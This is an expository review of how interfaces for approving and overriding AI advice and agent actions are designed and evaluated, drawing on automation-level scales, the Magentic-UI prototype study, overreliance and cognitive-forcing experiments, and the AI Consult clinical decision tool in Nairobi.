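# Interfaces for shared decisions between people and AI systems: how approval and override are designed and how well they work

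## The points at which a person can decide, and how designs are tested

People increasingly make decisions together with AI systems. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's suggested finding, and a programmer may let a coding tool edit files but keep the right to refuse a deletion. The interface consists of the screens, messages and buttons that determine which decisions reach the person, when they do, and what the person can still change. Engineers worked on the same problem in cockpits, chemical plants and undersea vehicles long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

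### Systems that advise and systems that act

Some AI systems only give recommendations, and nothing further happens until a person responds. Others carry out the work themselves, and developers usually call these agents, though the word has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which is based on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. For interface design, it is enough to define an agent as an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files.

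Approval is explicit permission that a person gives before a plan or action goes ahead. An override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse what the system recommended or did. In a takeover, the person does part of the task directly while the agent pauses.

A person can easily override advice by doing something else. Overriding an agent can be difficult or impossible once it has sent an email or deleted a file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) places advice and action on one scale of delegated authority, which runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. The paper treats authority as separate from ability, since a model can hold broad credentials or none regardless of how capable it is. It divides a working agent into four parts: the model, the environment it acts on, the person or institution that delegates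 authority, and the "harness", which is the software that supplies the model's tools, permissions and user controls. Approval prompts and pause buttons are part of the harness, so a developer can add or remove them without changing the model.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user, and argues that this is a deliberate choice. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs in the background unsupervised.

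### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of this kind goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), an MIT report on remotely controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A later wording appears in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. The scale has ten levels. At the first, the person gets no help. At the next three, the system only gives advice, offering the full set of options at level two, a shortlist at level three and a single suggestion at level four. From level five the system can act. At level five it acts if the person approves, at level six it first allows a limited time for a veto, and at level seven it acts at once and reports afterwards. At level eight it reports only if asked, and at level nine only if it decides a report is necessary. At level ten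 it acts without human intervention.

The middle of the scale matters most for agents, and the differences between its levels are easiest to see when the person does nothing. For example, an agent may be about to cancel a hotel booking while its user is at lunch. If the agent acts only when approved, the booking still stands when the user gets back. If it acts unless vetoed, it cancels the booking when the countdown ends, although the user never agreed. If it acts and then reports, the user comes back to a message and can override the agent only by reversing the cancellation, which depends on the hotel. Moving up one level can therefore greatly change who bears the consequences of inattention, even though it looks like a small design change.

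A single ladder of levels doesn't show that a system can be more automated at one stage of a task than at another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and divided it into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level for each. A travel agent program might search hundreds of flights without asking anyone but wait for approval to pay. Under the FAA standard, automation that helps choose an action should go no further than suggesting a preferred option where a task carries more uncertainty and risk. An agent that asks permission and then makes the payment itself is one level above that limit.

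For AI agents, Feng and colleagues replaced the ten levels with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Each role gives the user different controls. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time, while a consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same roles. In its summary, an approver hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor.

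### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued from experience with process plants and flight decks that each step up the scale makes the person's job harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching for faults and stepping in when one occurs, and people are badly placed to do either.

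Monitoring is the first stage at which people fail. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The FAA later set 20 minutes as the longest stretch of pure monitoring that a design should require. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

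Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a plant operator to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more variables. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only ask whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the original decisions, it is unclear what the operator should judge the results by.

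Stepping in is no easier, because skills fade without practice and the person doesn't know the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, since manual control becomes necessary only when something has gone wrong.

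This only partly carries over to software agents. The hardest cases in the 1983 paper are processes that someone must stabilise because nobody can simply stop them, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap, and most agents working in a browser or a code folder can pause with little disruption. However, pausing an agent doesn't show the user what it has been doing. The vigilance problem may even get worse as agents improve, because a reviewer who finds one error in a thousand actions has less reason to keep looking than one who finds an error in ten.

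### One task with every control in it

Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, built for studying how people work with agents. It puts most of the controls in current use on a single screen. A lead program, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan and assigns its steps to specialised agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. It treats the user as another member of this team and can assign steps to them too.

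The screen has three parts. A panel on the left lists the user's sessions, one for each task, and marks any that need input. The middle holds the conversation: the plan, running text updates and a box for typing. The right side shows the live browser that the agent controls, and the user can click in it as in any other browser. As the agent works, each step of the plan becomes a banner that collapses when the step is complete, and a progress bar counts the steps.

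In the paper's example, an employee types a request for a shuttle to work the next day, and six mechanisms apply.

- Co-planning, in which a person and an agent edit the agent's plan together, comes first: the employee makes sure the plan uses the correct booking link, settles the pick-up spot, and accepts the plan.
- Co-tasking covers the shared work after that, and includes takeover: the employee interrupts the agent and picks a different seat by clicking in the agent's browser.
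- Action approval holds back consequential steps, so the agent calls the employee in to enter the payment details and approve the booking.
- Multi-tasking lets the employee open a second session, meanwhile, to have newly released research papers summarised.
- Answer verification comes at the end, when the employee goes back through the agent's recorded actions to confirm that it booked the right shuttle.
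- Memory saves the finished workflow as a plan that the employee can run again on another day.

This errand spans several levels of the older scales. The agent makes the booking only if the employee approves it. It scrolls through a timetable without asking, and the employee can read about it afterwards. Most actions in between come close to "acts unless vetoed", since the interface animates the agent's next move in the browser and the employee can pause at any time. But this veto works only if the employee is watching, which is less likely with a second session open. Readers therefore learn very little about a product from a label such as "human in the loop" (the usual phrase for any design that keeps a person involved) unless they also know which actions fall under which rule.

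### The twelve-person study

Mozannar and colleagues tested the design with 12 people in one-hour sessions. None had used Magentic-UI before, but they were not typical of the public, since 83% had used a research agent in the previous 30 days and half had used an agent that operates a computer. After a short orientation, they watched a demonstration of booking an appointment at an Apple Store, then oversaw the system as it looked for a Microsoft lab's publications.

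In the main part, participants had three tasks to run at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant, collecting every tuna appetiser on a recipe site into an alphabetical spreadsheet file, and working out what a family of four would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The researchers chose tasks whose results needed checking and that were likely to set off the controls under study. Participants thought aloud as they worked, then filled in questionnaires and sat for an interview. The researchers left out memory because an hour is too short to test it.

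One of the questionnaires was the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard set of ten statements about a product, half favourable and half unfavourable, which people rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The scale converts their answers to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. Magentic-UI scored 74.58, which is respectable for a prototype, since large collections of SUS results average about 70. Three quarters of the 12 participants found the system easy to use, and 11 did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five (41.7%) agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

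Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because people don't need much help with web tasks, or because this format doesn't suit frequent use. Slowness could be another reason, since eight of the 12 participants complained about it. None of these explanations is about how well the controls work. The sample is also very small. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random, a result of five out of 12 would be compatible with anything from about 19% to 68% of the wider population.

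Even with a larger sample, the usability score of 74.58 could not be credited to co-planning or action approval, because nobody in the study did the same tasks with a control switched off. An hour with a new tool is also too short to produce approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar permission prompts. Zhu and Cai likewise note that the Magentic-UI evaluation as a whole does not show that supervision with many approvals stays effective over long periods or at high volume. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the system makes anyone more productive.

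The same paper also reports a test in which a language model played the user. The test used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question and was told to guide without giving the answer away. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the questions alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, and it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. This is good evidence that a little well-informed help improves results substantially. However, some of the gain came from the helper rather than from the collaboration, because the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. A simulated user also never gets bored or looks away, so this kind of experiment cannot test for the weaknesses that Bainbridge described. Both tests date from April and May 2025 and used models that are now old. Better models would change how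 often the agent needs help, but would probably have much less effect on how people behave when a prompt appears.

### Measuring whether a control works

Researchers can measure how well a control stops mistakes by its catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer stops. The reviewer may be a person or an automated reviewer, which is a separate model or classifier that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The catch rate is meaningful only alongside the rate of false refusals, the share of correct or harmless items that the reviewer stops, because a reviewer that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate.

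Raising a reviewer's catch rate tends to raise its false refusal rate too. The FAA standard warns that an alarm system tuned to miss nothing will give frequent false alarms, and that users will then ignore it, mistrust it or turn it off. The problem is worse when dangerous actions are rare, because even a reviewer with seemingly good rates can then stop mostly harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 agent actions are dangerous, a reviewer that catches 90% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones will stop nine dangerous actions and about 50 harmless ones.

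When a person decides whether to accept an AI system's output or action, accepting a wrong one is usually called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. Older work on automation uses "misuse" and "disuse" for much the same pair. Studies need to report the two separately because overall accuracy can hide either one. If an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a person who accepts everything without reading it is also right in 90 cases but catches none of the 10 errors.

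Controls also take effort to use. Researchers commonly measure this effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers combine the six ratings, with or without weights, into one score, usually from 0 to 100, where a higher number means a heavier load. A low score may mean that the interface made checking easier or that people stopped checking.

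Studies use different tasks and different scales, so comparing them takes a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation (roughly, the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a correction for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the group averages, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. Suppose 12 people with a new interface catch seven planted errors on average, 12 people with the old one catch six, and the pooled standard deviation is two. The raw difference is half a standard deviation, and the correction reduces it to a g of about 0.48. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The sign shows only which group had the higher average.

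SUS and NASA-TLX record what people felt, so their results can differ from those of catch rates and reliance, which record what people let through. Users notice every delay and superfluous prompt and mark the product down for them, but they don't notice the errors they miss, at least not before the questionnaire. A control can also make people feel safe, and people who feel safe may look less closely; the FAA standard warns that constantly reliable automation tends to make users monitor it less vigilantly.

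One participant in the Magentic-UI study felt confident leaving several tasks to run unattended because "it looks like a lot of safeguards have been implemented". Within the hour, the same person noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from somewhere other than the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and accepted the result anyway, saying "I'm just gonna trust it." The approval step would not have helped, because it is meant to stop irreversible or harmful actions, and reading the wrong website is neither. A single remark cannot establish that the safeguards made this person more lenient. To test that, researchers would have to plant a known number of errors and compare people who have the safeguards with people who don't.

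## Advice that a person can accept or override

In the simplest kind of shared decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the choice. Researchers have run many experiments with known errors on this arrangement. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation for testing how psychologists and AI systems work together on diagnoses, gives the psychologist buttons to accept, override or defer. Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton (2024), in *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes*, describe "the system recommends, then the clinician decides" as the standard model in clinical software, and warn that it can leave the clinician less involved. Designers still have to decide details such as when the advice appears and how much effort it takes to refuse it.

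### Whether people and AI systems decide better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly concern advice.

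The paper compares people who had AI help with two baselines. They did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The negative figure means that using only the stronger party would, on average, have given better results than combining them, not that AI advice made people worse. The second baseline is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance which party is stronger.

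The result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying bird photos, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the advice is wrong.

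Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, screen and extract data from experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and puts the gain over people alone at 0.53. It puts the loss against whichever of the person or the AI does better alone at −0.35, though this figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes. The human checks on the agents' work were small, so the data probably contain some extraction errors. If AI systems keep improving, AI alone will outperform people on more tasks, and the earlier analysis found losses on tasks of that kind.

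Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, report counts that help explain why a person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone. In their study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about choosing meals for diabetes management, first alone and then after seeing the AI's suggestion. By their counts, people were right 64.6% of the time alone and 67.5% with the suggestion, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, people gave up 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with (46%). When the suggestion was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). They were about as likely to give up a right answer after bad advice as to correct a wrong one after good advice. A better interface would help people keep more of their right answers and correct more of their wrong ones.

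### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Advice that appears first can stop people from forming a view of their own. It also discourages them from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, but it also made people with advice more willing to override it and more accurate.

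The obvious remedy is to ask for the person's answer first. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. This order also leaves a record of what the person would have done unaided, so an organisation can later check whether the advice helped.

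People who have already committed to an answer tend to give advice too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, cites earlier studies that found this with human advisers, and its own estimates are consistent with them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation. Participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time.

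Some people also refuse advice because of how accepting it would look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise their first answer when the AI disagreed with it. Those whose image was at stake followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, and the answers they kept instead were right about a quarter of the time.

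A third option is to show advice only on request. In the first study of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence predicted accuracy less well among people who had asked for advice. In the second study, simply being shown advice did not have this effect, so the difference may come from who chooses to ask.

Asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's advice reduces the risk that they will accept wrong advice, but may increase the risk that they will reject correct advice. It makes most sense when the person is about as accurate as the AI or more so, because their independent answer is then worth protecting. When the AI is much more accurate, it may mainly lead people to keep their own wrong answers.

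### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence figure is meant to help people accept the AI's strong answers and examine its weak ones. This works only if the figure is calibrated, so that answers labelled 80% are right about 80% of the time, and if the person does better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which the second condition was not met. Participants accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as intended, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

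Chen and colleagues report a better result. After the second answer, participants answered a third time with one of six kinds of support, and 18 people used each kind. Accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.004) in the group that saw the AI's confidence next to an estimate of their own confidence. This is the paper's most dependable finding about a single kind of support, because its statements about whether text or visual explanations raised accuracy contradict each other. But the group was small, and nobody answered a third time without support, so part of the gain could have come from having another chance to think.

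The level of detail at which a display marks uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on single words or word fragments, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations are supposed to prompt checking, but they led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because people treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

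People may also pay little attention to the AI's confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the score did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the accompanying explanation.

### What explanations add

Explanations often make people more confident without making them more accurate, although in principle they let a person find the faulty step behind a wrong recommendation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants saw the AI's prediction first and an explanation afterwards. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged (49.8% before and 48.8% after), while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a similar result from experiments with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised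 confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations don't always raise confidence, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none, and found no difference in people's confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was between 5.80 and 5.86 when the advice was right, and between 5.59 and 5.76 when it was wrong. This drop in confidence is statistically significant, but too small to be of much use as a warning.

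*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes overreliance as the result of a trade-off in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they expect to gain from it, and accept the advice if checking takes too much effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence from five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task independently. For example, a tool that advises on a contract could link to the clause behind its answer, which takes seconds to check, whereas three paragraphs of reasoning could take as long to check as the contract takes to read.

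Explanations can also lead people to rely on an AI too little. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some participants mistakenly overrode the AI because they disagreed with a detail of its explanation, sometimes a trivial one.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, but in the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. A larger gain over people alone is also weak evidence of better judgement, because people can achieve it by accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right.

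### Cognitive forcing

If people skip explanations because checking takes effort, a designer can try to make them think before they see or accept the advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, which uses checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an influential early test of cognitive forcing on AI advice.

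Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs delayed the same content:

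- In "on demand", participants had to click a button to see it.
- In "update", they answered alone first and could then change their answer.
- In "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

The researchers also included a version with no AI, and most participants tried two versions. The results for finding the right ingredient and the users' ratings were as follows.

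| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1–5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it frequently (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

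The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people who received wrong advice under them still did much worse than people who received no advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the scored questions came with wrong advice, the averages imply that accuracy on the remaining questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad, although the paper doesn't test this drop directly. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

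The forcing designs lowered satisfaction less than the paper's abstract suggests. Of the ratings that compare ordinary and forcing designs, only complexity differed significantly, although the abstract says that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Even so, a product team that chooses designs by user ratings may end up with the ones that let the most errors through.

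Forcing also helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, more than it helped the others. When the advice was wrong, their share of fully correct replacements rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In the Chen study, people who had to rate their own confidence and estimate the AI's did not become significantly more accurate. One participant said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase".

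Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on 214 people who were reviewing AI-written plans and drafts for office writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the control group. The paper nonetheless concludes that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no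 question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Users found the "what if" question more helpful, although the "what if" group had the highest rate of overreliance.

The 2021 experiment therefore shows that forcing can work on short tasks with one clear answer, but other tasks need their own tests. A warning may be an easier alternative. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of three experiments on classifying tissue samples, found that a warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the main design, participants classified 60 samples with AI help and then 25 without it, so the researchers could see whether the bias remained once the advice stopped.

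### The effort of overriding

An interface can unintentionally make accepting easier than overriding. If the software fills in the recommended answer, accepting takes no work, while overriding means typing something else. If the person answers first, as in Buçinca's "update" design, their own answer stands unless they change it. A designer who wants people to consider both options seriously can make them take similar effort.

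Some organisations may want to go further and require a written reason for each override. The reasons could help them learn which recommendations are bad, but they also put the disagreement on record. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, wanted clear recommendations and the freedom to ignore them. They worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with the AI, especially if the patient's record stored its recommendation. If only overrides require a reason, clinicians could protect themselves by accepting advice they think is wrong. None of the experiments above tested such a rule. Asking for a reason in a sample of acceptances too could reduce the pressure to accept.

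### AI Consult: advice during real medical visits

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied advice in working clinics. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Its main users are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. When an officer finishes a field in the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the tool checks the notes in the background and returns one of three colours:

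- Green is a tick that signals no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that signals moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a safety-critical problem. The officer has to view and acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision as it is.

The officer therefore writes something down before any advice appears, and only the most serious advice interrupts the work. Penda tried other designs first. From 2019 it used rule-based reminders for some common conditions, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, while Penda was also working to improve quality in other ways. But the rules covered few situations. The first version of AI Consult, in 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

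Testing the new version revealed problems that would have been hard to predict. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Before Penda added the green tick, officers waited in case an alert was coming. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the officer's unfinished notes, which could set off a series of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda also loosened the threshold for gaps in the patient's history because too many red alerts lead to alert fatigue, the clinical counterpart of approval fatigue.

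Penda tracked ignored alerts with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category was still red. If an officer acted on an alert, the tool ran again and would probably return yellow or green. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half it ran invisibly, so Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians who never saw an alert.

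At first the alerts made little difference, because requiring clinicians to acknowledge a pop-up was not enough to make them act on it. Both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

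In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, based on notes from 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

These results call for some caution because OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The physicians saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could reduce the errors they found more than it changed the care itself. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, not a significant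 difference.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), was designed around patient outcomes and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. However, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not establish whether the tool benefits patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because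 treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians must have partly followed the advice in at least 289 of these, because they fully followed or ignored it in only 427 cases overall. A system that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would miss these partial responses.

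The laboratory experiments on forcing mainly studied people accepting bad advice, but clinicians in these clinics often failed to act fully on good advice. Workload may be part of the reason. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She said an alert about a baby's raised heart rate led her to find signs of a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She also said the tool's recommendations were seldom wrong but were helpful only about half the time.

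## Reviewing and editing a plan before the work starts

An agent's plan is also a form of advice, but the agent acts on it as soon as the person agrees. Mozannar and colleagues describe co-planning as putting in effort early to save more later, since an agent can work for minutes or hours before a misunderstanding shows. They expect four benefits. Co-planning can settle an ambiguous request, and it lets people add what they know, for example that only the manufacturer's website officially sells the right charger for their laptop. People may also plan better than the agent in some fields. Finally, someone who has seen the plan may not need to watch the work so closely. This last benefit is the least certain, because it depends on the person understanding the plan and the agent keeping to it.

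### Co-planning in Magentic-UI

In Magentic-UI, planning goes through these stages:

1. The user types a task. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question about it before planning anything.
2. The Orchestrator drafts a plan, sometimes after a web search. The plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. To put the latest papers on a topic into a spreadsheet file, for example, the web agent finds the papers and the coding agent writes the file.
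3. The user can rewrite the steps directly, comment on them in the chat, or ask for a new plan. The Orchestrator works the changes into an updated plan, and the user can repeat this as often as they like.
4. The work starts only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".
5. During the work, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the plan still fits. If it doesn't, the Orchestrator drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it.

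The steps are in plain language because most people would struggle to check a plan written as a program, even though a program could express more. The plans are also short. On three of the four benchmarks the researchers ran, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine, so a user can read any of these plans in under a minute.

Most of the 12 people in the user study liked this part of the system. Seven edited plans before the work began, usually to add personal preferences, and one called co-planning their favourite part of the interface from a safety point of view. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three complained that the agent ignored their changes, and five found the plans wordy or thought single steps contained too many ideas. Ten tried to change the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success, and one of them felt the agent had "a set idea of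 what it wanted to do".

Three participants thought it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just requested. Renewed approval is useful when the agent changes the plan on its own. When the user requested the change, they only need to check that the agent understood the request, and highlighting the altered steps might be enough for that. Three participants asked for plan changes to be more visible.

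Another participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them and they did not know exactly how it worked. First-time users know what they want but may not know which plans the agent can carry out.

### Steps that the person does

In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator decides who does each step, and it turns to the user only after trying the other agents. Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a document editor for scientists, leaves this choice to the user. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent suggests several plans. The researcher picks one, edits it like any bulleted list, and uses a switch on each step to assign it to the agent or to themselves. The agent can run through the whole plan or stop after each step, but it always pauses at steps assigned to the researcher.

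The design came from interviews with nine doctoral students, who were happy to hand literature searches to an AI but wanted to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One student valued doing that reasoning "because the process is as helpful as the final result". Assigning a step to the researcher also makes it harder to proceed without thinking than an approval button does, because the researcher has to produce something or hand the step back to the AI.

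Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface to the same agent, using open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer (median rating 4 versus 3 on a five-point scale, p = 0.005) and not significantly harder to use. In Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 plan steps (33%) and reassigned 15. The chat interface had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the editable plan from the effects of Cocoa's other features, such as editing the results of each step.

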